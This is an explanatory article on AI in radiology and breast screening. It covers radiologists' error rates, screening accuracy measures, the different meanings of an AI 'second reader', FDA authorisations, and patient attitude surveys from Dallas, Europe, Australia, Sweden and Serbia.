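# AI in radiology: how reliable it is, and why the public prefers it as a second reader

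## How scans are read and the roles AI can take

Radiology uses images of the inside of the body to find and follow disease: X-rays, computed tomography (CT), magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), ultrasound, and mammograms, which are X-rays of the breast. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* (Brady, 2016) cites an estimate of one billion examinations a year worldwide, most of which radiologists interpret.

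Artificial intelligence (AI) now does part of the work of reading scans. The software learns from large collections of past scans, then marks suspicious areas on a new one, scores the chance of disease or moves urgent cases up the queue. In most surveys, patients accept AI working alongside a radiologist but object to it replacing one. People often describe this as a preference for AI as a "second reader", which can mean two quite different arrangements. Whether the evidence supports either one depends on how well human readers perform without AI, and they perform less well than many patients probably assume.

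### One reader or two

A radiologist examines the images, compares them with any earlier scans, considers why the referring doctor requested the new scan, and writes a report. Brady, a radiologist in Cork, stresses that the report is an opinion. Some diagnoses are clear-cut, but most readings depend heavily on the patient's history and circumstances, and later information can overturn them.

Screening simplifies the reader's task. A screening programme invites people who have no symptoms, and the reader of each mammogram either clears the woman until the next round or recalls her for further tests.

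In the United States, a single radiologist usually makes that choice, sometimes with the help of detection software. Most European breast screening programmes, and the Australian one, use double reading instead. As Pearce, Carter and colleagues (2025) describe in *Implementing artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, two readers, who may be radiologists or radiographers, judge the same mammogram independently. If they disagree, a third reader or a consensus meeting decides, a step known as arbitration. Double reading finds more cancers while keeping recalls low, but it requires two specialists for every scan, and there is a worldwide shortage of them. That shortage is a major reason screening programmes are interested in AI.

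### How often radiologists err

A widely cited estimate is that 3–5% of radiology readings contain errors. The Colombian newspaper El Espectador repeated it in 2026, along with the figure that usually accompanies it, 40 million errors a year worldwide. Brady gives the same range and credits it to Leonard Berlin, a radiologist who published extensively on error and malpractice. The 40 million comes from multiplying one billion examinations by 4%. *Analysis of Perceptual Expertise in Radiology* attributes the 4% to research on radiologists in private practice, who read an ordinary mix of normal and abnormal scans. That research is a fairly narrow basis for a worldwide total.

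Berlin also cites a much higher figure, an average error rate of 30% in studies that look back over old scans. The two rates differ so much because they have different scans in the denominator. L. H. Garland, who pioneered research on these errors in the mid-twentieth century, found that radiologists misread about a third of the films that contained an abnormality, judged against a group of experts. Most scans in daily practice show nothing of note, which lowers the overall error rate. If one scan in eight were abnormal, a radiologist who misread a third of the abnormal scans and none of the normal ones would have an overall error rate of about 4%.

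The measured error rate also depends heavily on what counts as an error. A biopsy or an autopsy only sometimes proves a reading wrong. More often the test is whether the reading departs substantially from what the radiologist's peers would have concluded, and Brady prefers the word "discrepancy" for the many cases in which competent people could reasonably differ. In *Accuracy of Provisional Reports by Radiology Residents on Call*, consultants rechecked 993 CT and MRI scans that trainees had reported overnight. They disagreed with something in 14.5% of the reports, while 5.6% had discrepancies that could alter the patient's treatment and 1.8% had major ones. Senior radiologists in *Understanding Radiology Discrepancies* differed from trainees on 14% of 1,250 CT scans, but judged only 3% to contain clinically significant findings that the trainee should have caught. Trainees are not specialists,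 so these rates do not carry over to ordinary practice, though the gap between the rates of any disagreement and of serious misses probably does.

Experienced readers are also an inconsistent standard. Brady describes a 2010 study at Massachusetts General Hospital in which three specialists reread 60 abdominal and pelvic CT scans without knowing who had originally reported them. They had major disagreements with colleagues' reports in 26% of cases and with their own earlier reports in 32%. The sample is small, but disagreement this frequent is hard to blame on a few bad radiologists.

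Hindsight inflates the retrospective figures further. In a 1993 study that Brady lists, reviewers examined earlier mammograms of women who had since been diagnosed with breast cancer. They found signs of the cancer in 41% of the images when reading blind, and in 75% once they knew where it had appeared.

According to Brady, 60–80% of radiology errors are perceptual, meaning that the radiologist never notices a visible abnormality. In the rest, the radiologist sees the abnormality but misjudges it. One review of 1,269 errors at a US Army medical centre attributed 22% to "satisfaction of search", in which a radiologist finds one abnormality and then doesn't look hard enough for others. The case for AI assistance is most intuitive for missed abnormalities, because software examines every part of an image equally thoroughly.

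### Measuring a reader

A single error rate combines missed cancers and false alarms, so researchers report several measures. Suppose, for example, that 10,000 women attend screening and 60 of them have breast cancer. One reader, human or AI, judges every mammogram with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 97%.

| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled | 48 | 298 | 346 |
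| Cleared | 12 | 9,642 | 9,654 |
| Total | 60 | 9,940 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the reading flags, here 48 of 60, or 80%. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom the reading clears, here 9,642 of 9,940, or 97%. The recall rate is 346 in 10,000, about 3.5%, and roughly six out of seven recalled women do not have cancer. Negative predictive value is the share of cleared people who do not have the disease, here 9,642 of 9,654, or about 99.9%.

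For a rare disease, a high negative predictive value or a low error rate proves little unless sensitivity is also high. Developers have an obvious reason to quote the negative predictive value, since it sounds nearly perfect. But a reader who called every woman normal without looking would score 99.4%, because 9,940 of the 10,000 women have no cancer. That is only half a percentage point below the reader in the example, who finds 48 cancers. The overall error rate is even more misleading. The reader in the example is wrong about 310 women, or 3.1%, which is well within the usual human range despite missing one cancer in five. The reader who never looks is wrong about only 60, or 0.6%.

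The invented numbers are close to real ones. Pearce and colleagues report that for every 10,000 women screened in Australia, the programme recalls about 500 and finds cancer in about 60 of them. Of every 10,000 women it clears, eight or nine are diagnosed with breast cancer within two years. Doctors call these interval cancers. Some were visible on the mammogram but the readers missed them, and others grew quickly afterwards. No one can tell at the time of screening which women were wrongly cleared, so estimating sensitivity requires follow-up.

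Double reading needs arbitration because two readers together raise many more false alarms than one. If the programme had two such readers and their mistakes were unrelated, which is unrealistic, at least one of them would flag about 58 of the 60 cancers. At least one would also flag about 587 healthy women, nearly twice as many as a single reader does, and recalling them all would not be worth the extra cancers found. The disagreements, nearly 600 of them, therefore go to arbitration, where someone has to pick out about 19 cancers from about 580 false alarms.

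Real readers' mistakes overlap because a faint cancer is hard for anyone to see, so the true gain from a second reader is smaller than this. An AI system is therefore more useful alongside a human reader the less its mistakes resemble the human's. Curtis Langlotz, a Stanford University radiologist quoted in El Espectador, imagines software that finds 95% of lung nodules where radiologists find 90%. He would still keep the radiologist, who would catch some of the 5% that the software misses.

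### Five roles for AI

The roles that developers and screening programmes have proposed for AI run from helper to sole reader.

In **decision support**, the AI shows marks, scores or suggestions to a radiologist, who makes the decision. The radiologist still reads every scan, but not independently of the AI, and may fall into automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated suggestion even when other evidence shows it is wrong.

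An **added second reader** is AI that checks a scan a radiologist also reads, without replacing any human reading. It differs from decision support in that the AI reaches its own verdict and the radiologist can form a view before seeing it. In practice the two roles overlap. When Pearce and colleagues asked Australian women about AI that supplements current practice, they described two specialists who can both see the AI's results, which is strictly speaking decision support.

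A **replacement second reader** is an AI that takes the place of one of the two humans in double reading. One specialist and the AI both read each scan, and disagreements can still go to arbitration.

**Triage** means that the AI sorts scans by risk to decide how many humans read them, or in what order. The mildest form only reorders the queue, so that a radiologist sees a suspected brain haemorrhage sooner. A stronger form gives low-risk mammograms one human reader instead of two. Pearce and colleagues asked their respondents about a still stronger form, in which specialists would examine only the half of the scans that the AI did not rate as very low risk, and no human would look at the rest.

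For that unread half, triage has already become **autonomous reporting**, in which the AI issues a result for a scan no radiologist has read.

How much human reading each role leaves depends on where the programme started. The table leaves arbitration aside.

| Role of the AI | Humans per scan, where one normally reads | Humans per scan, where two normally read |
|---|---|---|
| Decision support | 1 | 2 |
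| Added second reader | 1 | 2 |
| Replacement second reader | Does not arise | 1 |
| Triage | 1, or 0 for the lowest-risk scans | 2, 1 or 0, depending on risk |
| Autonomous reporting | 0 | 0 |

"Second reader" can mean the role in either the second or the third row, and the two differ in most practical respects. An added second reader saves no reading time and may add some, because somebody has to deal with its false alarms. The patient loses nothing unless the AI leads the radiologist to abandon a correct reading. A replacement second reader is meant to reduce the workload, and it removes close to half of the human readings in a double-reading programme. Its effect on the patient depends on how the AI compares with the specialist it replaces, and on how much its mistakes differ from those of the remaining specialist. A trial of either arrangement is therefore weak evidence about the other.

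The meaning of "second reader" also varies by country. In the United States, one radiologist normally reads a mammogram, so AI as a second reader can only mean an extra check. In Europe or Australia, it may well mean that one fewer radiologist reads the scan. Patients may not realise this. Pearce and colleagues surveyed 802 people, and only 21% knew that two radiologists review each mammogram and call in a third if they disagree. A woman who believes that one doctor reads her scan will naturally assume that a "second reader" is an extra check.

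### What the US regulator has authorised

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, keeps a public list of those that use AI. The FDA revised the list on 4 September 2026 (*CDRH New*, 2026). Later that month, Mesko (2026), in *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*, counted 1,614 devices on the list, of which 1,230 (76%) came under radiology. Cardiovascular devices were second, with 154.

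The total depends on the date of the count. In *Three in Four FDA Authorizations of AI Medical Devices Were in Radiology* (2026), the software company GigHz publicised a peer-reviewed tally by its founder, which ran only to December 2025 and found 1,094 radiology records out of 1,430. The FDA also adds some devices to its list late, once it has published the summaries of its decisions. "Radiology" here is the name of the FDA panel that reviewed the device, so the 1,230 include products that measure or process images without judging whether the patient is ill.

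The FDA's categories for software that judges scans cover some of the more limited roles AI can take. Its notice *Medical Devices; Exemption From Premarket Notification* (2025) refers to computer-aided detection, diagnosis, and triage and notification. The notice concerned a petition to exempt such products from part of the FDA's review before sale. The agency denied the petition in April 2026, citing variable performance and the risk of false results, according to *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* in Becker's Hospital Review.

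The review is lighter than many patients might expect. Of the 1,614 devices, 1,553 came through the 510(k) route, which requires a company to show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Mesko notes that this requires no new clinical trials. TechTarget's *Less than 1% of FDA-cleared AI devices tested for clinical benefits* described a study of 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had cleared by early December 2025. The researchers could link 34 to a registered prospective trial, which follows patients forward from the start. They found three devices that had been evaluated for outcomes such as death, illness or hospital readmission. Radiology accounted for 78% of the devices in the study, and only about 1% of the radiology devices were linked to a prospective trial.

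## What mammography patients in Dallas said about AI

In early 2023, UT Southwestern Medical Center in Dallas built AI into the software its radiologists use to read mammograms. Between February and August of that year, researchers there asked women who came for screening what they thought of AI reading their scans. *Patient Perception of Artificial Intelligence Use in Interpretation of Screening Mammograms* (Ozcan, Dogan and colleagues, 2025) reports that 71.0% of the 518 respondents preferred AI as a second reader. Only 23 women (4.44%) were comfortable with AI reading the mammogram alone. The other 127 chose neither option.

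The questionnaire had 29 closed questions, some on a five-point scale, and came in English and Spanish. The researchers took its topics from an earlier qualitative study of patients' views, which covered accuracy, efficiency, accountability and contact with the doctor, among other things. When a research fellow or front-desk employee was free, they offered women the form. At other times, the only invitation was a sign in the waiting area. About one in seven of the 3,495 women screened at the clinic took part. Participants resembled the whole group in age and ethnicity. Two-thirds of participants had at least a college degree, and 43% had a household or personal income above $100,000 a year.

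### An extra check

Ozcan and colleagues present their main result under the question "Would You Agree with AI to Read Your Mammogram?" Women accepted AI in two roles, which they describe as "alone" and "as a second reader". One radiologist normally reads each mammogram in Dallas, so a patient there would almost certainly have taken "second reader" to mean an extra check.

Ozcan summed up the result in Allegretto's *More women welcome AI assistance for mammography exams*, on the radiology news site AuntMinnie: "They want AI to assist, not replace, the human reader." That is a fair summary for this clinic, but it doesn't show whether women in a European programme would accept AI in place of one of their two readers.

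The hospital's AI shows its results beside the mammogram while the radiologist is reading, according to UT Southwestern's *Most patients support AI to help read mammograms with doctor oversight* (2026). That makes it decision support rather than a fully independent second reader, so a woman who pictured two separate opinions was getting one, which the software might have influenced. Dogan, who directs breast imaging research at the centre, said in the same piece that the hospital had previously used older detection software in much the same way, with prompts laid over the images.

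The clinic already offered AI assistance, and only reading by AI alone was hypothetical, but many respondents may not have known this. The hospital's general consent wording mentions that radiologists may use AI. However, 74.1% of the women said that someone should ask their permission before AI interprets a mammogram, and they may not have meant general wording like this.

### Who should check whom

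The women's preference for a human was clearest when they imagined an abnormal result. If AI had flagged the scan, 88.9% wanted a radiologist to review it before they booked further tests, while 51.3% wanted AI to review a scan that a radiologist had flagged. Both figures include women who would "probably" or "definitely" want the review. They cover only the 359 women who answered both questions, but the gap is far too large to be due to chance.

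Patients distinguished much less between the radiologist and the AI when the two disagreed. If only the radiologist flagged the mammogram, 94.2% said they would have a diagnostic examination, compared with 92.6% if only the AI did, a difference that was not statistically significant. Women who did not want AI reading alone were still willing to have the examination when the AI flagged a scan that a radiologist had called normal.

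This is a sensible answer for an individual woman, since a missed cancer is worse than an unnecessary appointment, but applying it across a whole programme would bring back the false alarms that arbitration is meant to remove. In the Radiological Society of North America article *Patients Support AI as Radiologist Backup in Screening Mammography*, Dogan suggested that patients who are sceptical of AI might become less willing to attend screening. The answers offer some reassurance about this, but the women in her survey had already come for screening, and people don't always do what they say they would do in a questionnaire.

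Most patients (57.1%) would also wait between several hours and a few days for a radiologist's reading, while 19.5% wanted an immediate result from AI. The first figure is probably too high, because the survey left out many of the patients who cared most about speed. The hospital carried out 6,850 screening examinations during the study, but the researchers surveyed only the floor that did nothing but screening. Most of the remaining women went to another floor that offered same-day readings, mainly because they had other appointments that day or had travelled a long way and preferred an immediate result.

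Doubts about accuracy explain only part of the resistance to AI reading mammograms alone. About 26% of respondents thought AI was worse than a radiologist at detecting breast cancer, 43% thought it was equally good and 15% thought it was better. So 58% rated AI at least equal to a radiologist, but only 4% would let it read their mammogram alone.

Their other worries give some idea why, although later surveys have explored the reasons more directly. Among the patients, 76.6% were concerned about having less contact with the radiologist, 74.1% about a lack of transparency, 73.0% about how well the AI works and 63.2% about bias. On data privacy, 35.5% were very or extremely concerned and another 29.5% were moderately concerned. If AI missed a cancer, 57.7% would hold everyone involved accountable and 14.9% the manufacturer.

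### Education, ethnicity and medical history

Ozcan and colleagues compared groups of women using odds ratios. A group's odds of accepting AI are the number of women who accept it for each one who doesn't. An odds ratio divides one group's odds by another's, so a ratio of 1 means the two groups have the same odds.

The odds of agreeing to AI were 2.05 times as high for women with more than a college degree as for less educated women, and 2.31 times as high for women who said they knew more about AI. The paper describes both groups as "approximately two times more likely" to agree, which overstates the difference because acceptance was already high. If 70% of the less educated women accepted AI, an odds ratio of 2.05 would mean that about 83% of the more educated women did.

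Non-Hispanic Black women were less likely to accept AI than non-Hispanic White women, with an odds ratio of 0.38. If 80% of White women accepted AI, that would correspond to about 60% of Black women. Hispanic and Asian women in the survey were also less likely to accept it, but the sample was too small to rule out chance. Black and Hispanic women were much more likely than White women to worry about bias, with odds ratios of 4.31 and 3.32. The confidence intervals are very wide (1.50 to 12.39 for Black women), so the direction of the difference is more certain than its size.

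Black women did not rate AI's accuracy detectably lower than White women did, but they were more concerned about privacy and the misuse of medical information (odds ratio 2.87). Ozcan and colleagues suggest that concerns about privacy and bias may have lowered Black women's acceptance of AI.

The researchers also infer from the results on education that teaching patients about AI could make them more willing to accept it. That is possible, but a single survey can't show it. People who like AI may read more about it, and education is correlated with income, insurance and past experience of medical care, which could themselves affect acceptance.

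Medical history made no detectable difference to whether women accepted AI, but women whose mother, sister or daughter had had breast cancer seemed to want more checks of any kind. After adjustment for age, race, education and knowledge of AI, they were more likely to want a radiologist to review an AI alarm (odds ratio 3.02) and to want AI to review a radiologist's alarm (odds ratio 1.91).

Women with a previous abnormal mammogram were much more willing to have further tests when the readers disagreed. When only the AI had flagged an abnormality, their adjusted odds ratio for willingness was 10.69 (confidence interval 2.47 to 46.29). The interval is very wide because only 33 of the 445 women who answered both questions about disagreements said they would not have the examination in that situation.

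### The safety-net clinic

The same team later extended the survey to Parkland Health, the public "safety-net" system in Dallas, which serves people without insurance, and published the results online in December 2025. The ASCO Post's *Most Patients Support Use of AI in Mammogram Readings, Survey Reveals* gives the sample as 406 patients from Parkland, surveyed between April and June 2024, and 518 from the university hospital, surveyed between February and August 2023. The second group matches the first survey in size and dates, so these are evidently the same women, and the follow-up adds 406 people to the original study rather than independently repeating it.

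Press accounts give two figures for overall acceptance of AI among the 924 patients. UT Southwestern's announcement reports 71.5%. HealthDay's *Most women support AI assistance in mammogram interpretation* (2026) reports 74%, which it defines as accepting AI "alone or as a second reader". Radiology Business' *Survey data underscore need for tailored AI strategies in different healthcare settings* gives both figures, rounded, without explaining the difference.

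The 71.5% and 74% figures probably describe the same people. If 661 patients accepted AI as either a second reader or the sole reader, they make up 71.5% of all 924 patients, and 74% of those who answered if about 30 skipped the question. The 71.5% can't be the share who wanted AI only as a second reader, because adding the 6.6% who accepted it as the sole reader would bring the total to 78%, not 74%.

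On that reading, the comparable figure for the university hospital is 75.5%, which combines the 71.0% and the 4.4%. Subtracting the university hospital's patients from the totals gives a rough estimate for Parkland.

| Preferred role for AI | University hospital (518) | Parkland, estimated (406) |
|---|---|---|
| Second reader | 71% | about 57% |
| Only reader | 4% | about 9% |
| Neither, or no answer | 25% | about 33% |

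The published odds ratio for acceptance at Parkland, 0.71, implies a gap of similar size. If the estimates are right, Parkland patients were less willing to accept AI overall but about twice as likely to accept it as the only reader. The second difference is based on fewer than 40 people at Parkland.

Parkland patients were also more likely to rate AI as equal to or better than a radiologist at detecting cancer (odds ratio 1.54), and to want AI to read a scan after a radiologist had found something abnormal (odds ratio 1.83). Yet they accepted AI less often. This may have been partly because they worried more about data privacy (odds ratio 1.87). They also had less education and less knowledge of AI, and across both hospitals patients with more of either were more willing to accept it. According to UT Southwestern, the gap in acceptance disappeared after the researchers adjusted for age,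 education, income and race, so it seems to reflect differences between the patients more than between the hospitals themselves.

Answers to the accuracy question may also have reflected patients' opinions of radiologists. Patients compared AI with a radiologist, so someone with little confidence in radiologists could rate AI as equally accurate without having much confidence in it. Such a patient might well want each to check the other. This is speculation, but it would fit the greater demand at Parkland for AI to review a radiologist's finding.

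Comparisons between the two hospitals need some caution because the Parkland survey took place about a year later, when AI was constantly in the news. Opinions at the university hospital may have changed in the meantime.

The combined percentages can also be misleading. Across both hospitals, 84% of patients wanted a radiologist to review an AI finding, and 44% wanted AI to review a radiologist's. The share wanting AI review was 51.3% in the first survey, and adding a group more in favor of it should have raised that figure. The most likely reason it fell is that the first survey counted only women who answered both questions, while the follow-up counted everyone. The share who wanted to be informed or asked before AI read their mammogram hardly changed, at 73.8%, and nearly 60% still preferred to wait for a radiologist.

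### How much weight the answers can bear

Of the first 518 women, 76.5% said they knew little or nothing about AI, and one called herself an expert. Ozcan and colleagues acknowledge that some may not have understood AI despite a brief explanation, but argue that the answers still reflect what the public thinks without detailed knowledge. Their argument is reasonable, but opinions formed on so little information could change quickly once patients learn how AI performs or how often radiologists disagree.

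The low response rate is a more serious problem. The respondents resembled the other patients in age and ethnicity, but they may have differed in their attitude to AI, since women with an opinion on the subject have more reason to fill in a form about it. Ozcan and colleagues attribute much of the shortfall to limited staff availability. If they are right, the bias may be smaller than a 15% response rate suggests. About 70% of the hospital's patients had private insurance, which limits how far the first survey's results apply elsewhere. Adding Parkland broadened the range of patients, but they all still came from one city.

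A larger American survey avoids some of these weaknesses. *Opinions and Preferences Regarding Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Care Delivery* (Dontchos, Dodelzon and colleagues, 2025) reports on 3,532 questionnaires from breast imaging patients at eight practices, collected between October 2023 and October 2024 with a response rate of 69.9%. On general questions about AI in health care, 43% to 51% of respondents were undecided. Younger and more educated patients were more favourable, and non-White patients were more likely to worry that AI would work less well for some groups. A much better sample therefore supports the differences by education and the concerns about bias found in Dallas, although it was also mostly White and college-educated.

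The large undecided group need not contradict the 71% in Dallas, because the questions were different. A woman can have no view on AI in medicine and still choose an extra check on her own mammogram, particularly if she assumes it is free and harmless. But Radiology Business notes that some American providers charge patients extra for AI, and adding a second reader can also produce more false alarms. Wanting an extra check that is free and harmless is weaker evidence of support than still wanting it despite a fee or an unnecessary recall.

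## Attitudes in Europe and Australia, and the reasons people give

Researchers in Europe and Australia, where double reading is the norm, have asked women about a wider range of arrangements than the Dallas survey did, including AI that replaces one of the two readers. Support is usually lower when fewer humans read the scans, but many women who reject AI reading alone would accept it as one of two readers.

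### The options in each survey

The European survey most similar to the Dallas one comes from the breast clinic at Beaumont Hospital in Dublin, which sees patients who have symptoms, a history of cancer or another reason for follow-up. In *Patient perceptions and attitudes towards the use of artificial intelligence*, Singh, Crean and colleagues (2026) analysed 1,534 questionnaires that patients filled in between July and October 2024 while waiting for a scan. One consultant usually reads the mammograms in a clinic like this, so a radiologist plus AI meant an extra check, as in Dallas. The clinic didn't record how many patients attended, so the response rate is unknown.

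Ongena, Yakar and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, instead surveyed the general population, reaching Dutch women aged 16 to 75 through a nationally representative panel. AuntMinnie's *Are women ready for AI to read their mammograms?* reports that they surveyed over 900 women. In Norway, Holen, Martiniussen and colleagues (2024), in *Women's attitudes and perspectives on the use of artificial intelligence*, wrote to all 84,543 women whom the national programme invited for screening in the last months of 2022, and about 10% replied. Pesapane and colleagues surveyed women in Italy, and the review *Patients’ Perceptions and Attitudes to the Use of Artificial Intelligence* summarises their results. The Swedish survey in the last row of the table, from *The future of breast cancer screening* (Jonmarker, Strand and colleagues, 2019), is an outlier and needs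 to be discussed separately.

| Arrangement | Country | In favour | Against | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A radiologist and AI both read | Ireland | 61% | 13% | Singh and colleagues |
| AI as second reader | Netherlands | 46% | – | Singh and colleagues |
| AI at least as second reader | Italy | 77% | – | *Patients’ Perceptions and Attitudes* |
| Joining a study of AI as decision support | Norway | 64% | – | Holen and colleagues |
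| Joining a study of AI triage | Norway | 55% | – | Holen and colleagues |
| AI selects scans for a second reading | Netherlands | 31% | 42% | Radiology Business |
| AI alone | Ireland | 10% | 67% | Singh and colleagues |
| AI alone | Netherlands | – | 78% | Radiology Business |
| Computer alone | Sweden | 38% | – | Jonmarker and colleagues |

The results vary partly because the questions and samples differ. The Italian 77% includes anyone who would give AI a larger role than second reader, though 94% of the same women said a radiologist should always interpret the mammogram. The Norwegian figures measure willingness to join a study, which is a smaller commitment than endorsing a permanent change. Singh and colleagues suggest that their patients were more favourable than the Dutch women because many already had experience of mammograms or breast cancer treatment.

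Some people who didn't support a use of AI were neutral or undecided rather than opposed. A quarter of the Dublin patients neither agreed nor disagreed with a radiologist and AI reading together, and 27% of the Dutch women were undecided about letting AI select scans for a second reading. Opinion was much firmer on AI reading alone, which two-thirds of the Dublin patients and more than three-quarters of the Dutch women rejected.

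The Norwegian women preferred a combination of AI and one radiologist, which would remove one of the two human readers in a programme like Norway's. *Artificial intelligence and breast cancer screening in Serbia* (Jovanović, Vukićević and colleagues, 2026) describes a British survey with similar results. Women of screening age gave most support to AI as an aid or as a replacement for one reader, and least to AI as triage. They were neutral about replacing both readers. These two surveys are better evidence of support for AI replacing the second reader than anything from Dallas, although one Norwegian woman in ten is a weak basis for conclusions about the rest.

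### How much each feature matters

Pearce and colleagues ran a discrete choice experiment in Australia to test whether women dislike losing a human reader more than a slow result or a foreign owner. Asking about one arrangement at a time can't show this. In a discrete choice experiment, people choose between packages of features, and researchers work out from their choices how much each feature matters.

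Each of the 802 respondents saw ten pairs of imaginary screening programmes. The programmes differed in the AI's role, its accuracy, its owner, how well its training data represented women, what happened to patients' data, and how long results took. The respondent picked one programme from each pair, then said whether she would attend screening if that programme went ahead. Eight pairs followed a statistical design that let the researchers separate the effects of the features. The other two were checks on attention. In the first, one programme was plainly better than the other, and 91% of respondents chose it. The second repeated an earlier pair, and 74% gave the same answer both times.

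The analysis assumes that each feature adds a fixed weight to a programme's appeal, V. The probability of choosing programme A over programme B is then

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(V_B − V_A)).

People would choose each of two equally appealing programmes 50% of the time. Replacing one of the two radiologists with AI has a weight of −0.300, so people would choose a programme that did this about 43% of the time over an otherwise identical one that kept both. Each extra day of waiting has a weight of −0.030, so results would have to arrive ten days sooner (0.300 ÷ 0.030) to make up for replacing a radiologist. The table gives the same calculation for other changes.

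| Change | Weight | Share choosing the changed programme | Days faster needed to compensate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI replaces one of two radiologists | −0.300 | 43% | 10 |
| AI as triage | −0.628 | 35% | 21 |
| AI alone | −1.153 | 24% | 39 |
| International company owns the AI, not the health department | −0.840 | 30% | 28 |

The first three rows are compared with two radiologists who both see the AI's results. Australians currently wait about 14 days for their results, so even instant results would not make up for triage or AI alone. Replacing one reader is a much smaller loss, and smaller than handing the AI to a foreign company. Privacy made no detectable difference to the choices, although over a third of the Dallas women had said they were very or extremely concerned about it. People may sincerely worry about their data but be unwilling to give up much to protect it.

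The averages combine three groups that Pearce and colleagues identified. About 40% of the sample cared mainly about accuracy and showed no detectable aversion to AI reading alone. Another 42% were averse to AI and, by the same formula, would choose AI alone only about 5% of the time. The remaining 18% objected most to foreign ownership and to triage, but the estimates for them are very imprecise and imply, implausibly, that they preferred less accurate AI, so this group may be partly a product of the statistical model.

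Every programme on offer used AI, so the experiment can't show how many women would have preferred none, though their answers about attendance give some indication. While 57% said they would attend every time, 12% said they would never attend, even under the programme they had just chosen. Among women who had been screened before, the model predicted 5.3% lower attendance if AI replaced one reader than if it only supplemented two. This prediction is based on hypothetical choices, and the real effect could be smaller. But a programme that finds slightly more cancers among the women who attend could still find fewer overall if enough others stay at home.

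### Sweden and Serbia

Support for full automation was far higher in the Swedish survey than in any of the others. Between February 2018 and March 2019, Jonmarker and colleagues invited women to take part in the letter sent at the end of their screening round. Of the 2,196 who completed the survey, 38% preferred a computer-only examination. Women with more than 12 years of education were more likely to prefer this (odds ratio 1.66).

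Only 1.3% of the women who received the invitation responded, so enthusiasts may have shaped the result. The survey asked about "computerization" several years before AI chatbots became familiar, so respondents may have imagined something quite different from current software.

It is even unclear which arrangement the women trusted most. According to the abstract, the highest confidence went to "a computer-only reading followed by a physician reading". This could describe one procedure, in which a doctor reads after the computer, or a ranking, with the computer first and the doctor second. Jovanović and colleagues take it as a ranking, but *Developing a Typology of Women's Attitudes Towards AI Use* (Omori, Basnayake and colleagues, 2025) takes it to mean that women most trusted doctors and AI working together.

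Later interviews in Stockholm fit the second interpretation better. In *Women's perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography*, Viberg Johansson, Dembrower and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 women in early 2023 at a hospital where AI was reading mammograms alongside two radiologists as part of a trial. All of the women preferred humans to AI but would accept AI as long as one radiologist still took part in the initial reading. They also had great confidence in the health service, and some assumed that hospitals would adopt AI only if experts had already found it effective. This trust may partly explain why Swedish women are more relaxed about automation, but it would transfer poorly to a country where people think less of their hospitals.

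Jovanović and colleagues held two focus groups in Serbia in August 2024, with 17 women of screening age in Belgrade and Novi Sad. Most thought that radiologists alone should read mammograms, without any help from AI. A few would accept a doctor and AI together if the doctor made the final decision.

Much of the discussion was about the health system. Participants described long struggles to book a mammogram and equipment that kept breaking down, and one said the country had yet to reach the "elementary level" that should come before AI. They wanted to choose their own radiologist. Many judged doctors by personal acquaintance as well as competence, and software offers little to patients whose trust depends on knowing the doctor.

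The views of seventeen women can't establish what Serbians in general think, and the researchers don't claim that they do. Most participants also expected people to support AI if its results were visible and it had earned their trust. Still, the groups show that people can resist AI even as an extra check, a use that appears almost uncontroversial in the larger surveys.

### Mistakes and who answers for them

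Women in the interview studies judged mistakes by AI more harshly than mistakes by doctors. Participants in Stockholm told Viberg Johansson and colleagues that human error is understandable, but most expected health care technology to make no errors. Some said they would feel cheated if AI missed a cancer.

This looks like a double standard, since a missed cancer does the same damage whether a radiologist or AI misses it. But two of the women made a better argument, that a radiologist having a bad day misses a few cancers, while a software fault could repeat the same miss in every hospital that uses the software. That is a good reason to monitor AI closely and to keep a reader who doesn't share its faults, but a weaker reason to reject AI that makes fewer mistakes in total.

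Women disagree about who should answer for an error. In Dublin, 74% would hold both the radiologist and the software developer responsible if a radiologist and AI read a mammogram together and got it wrong, while 10% would blame only the radiologist. Singh and colleagues compare this with Italy, where 52% favoured shared responsibility, and the Netherlands, where 39% of women would hold only the radiologist responsible. Several of the Stockholm women thought a person had to remain responsible because a tool could not be accountable.

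When AI reports scans on its own, there is no radiologist to hold responsible for a mistake, which helps explain why women object to it. But keeping a radiologist for this reason doesn't guarantee a better reading. A radiologist who signs off the AI's results without looking closely would add very little protection, even though the patient could hold them responsible.

### The human reader's contribution

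Many women think radiologists offer more than accuracy when reading images. The Stockholm interviewees mentioned intuition and the ability to connect different pieces of information about a patient. The Serbian women mentioned empathy and being able to guide a doctor during an examination. AuntMinnie's *Women with AI knowledge more willing to be in AI imaging studies* reports that the most common concern in Norway was that machines would take over and human interaction would disappear (30.2%), ahead of a higher risk of overlooked cancers (25.4%).

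Women usually have little contact with a radiologist during screening, so AI would take little of it away. At the Stockholm hospital, a radiographer took the images in about five minutes and asked about symptoms, and a woman with a clear result received it by post around two weeks later. AI could replace all the radiologists who read her images without changing anything she saw. The loss of contact would matter more in a clinic for patients with symptoms, or after a recall, when someone has to explain a finding. Women who say they want human contact may also want someone to take their case seriously, which is reasonable even if they never meet the doctor.

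The value of a second pair of eyes came up often in interviews with 26 clients of BreastScreen Victoria, the screening programme in the Australian state of Victoria. Omori and colleagues carried these out in 2022, partly in groups, and sorted the women into four types:

- 13 **Enthusiasts** were excited about AI and expected it to improve screening.
- 8 **Practicalists** saw it as a useful tool for doctors.
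- 2 **Traditionalists** wanted human doctors in all circumstances.
- 3 **Guardians** worried about privacy, commercial motives or other wider risks.

Much of the enthusiasm came from personal experience. Judith, 71, was diagnosed with cancer within a year of an all-clear from the programme, and wished that both AI and a radiologist had looked at her earlier mammogram. Kath, 70, had a long, stressful recall that found no cancer, and hoped that a computer would have seen the image more clearly. Kim, 74, said two heads were better than one and didn't mind whether the second was a human or a computer.

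Kim's view supports using AI as an extra reader or in place of one of the two readers, provided the AI is good enough. Judith and Kath wanted AI to correct opposite errors, a missed cancer and a false alarm, but a system set to catch more cancers will usually recall more healthy women. After the interviewer explained this trade-off, the Stockholm women clearly preferred more recalls to more missed cancers.

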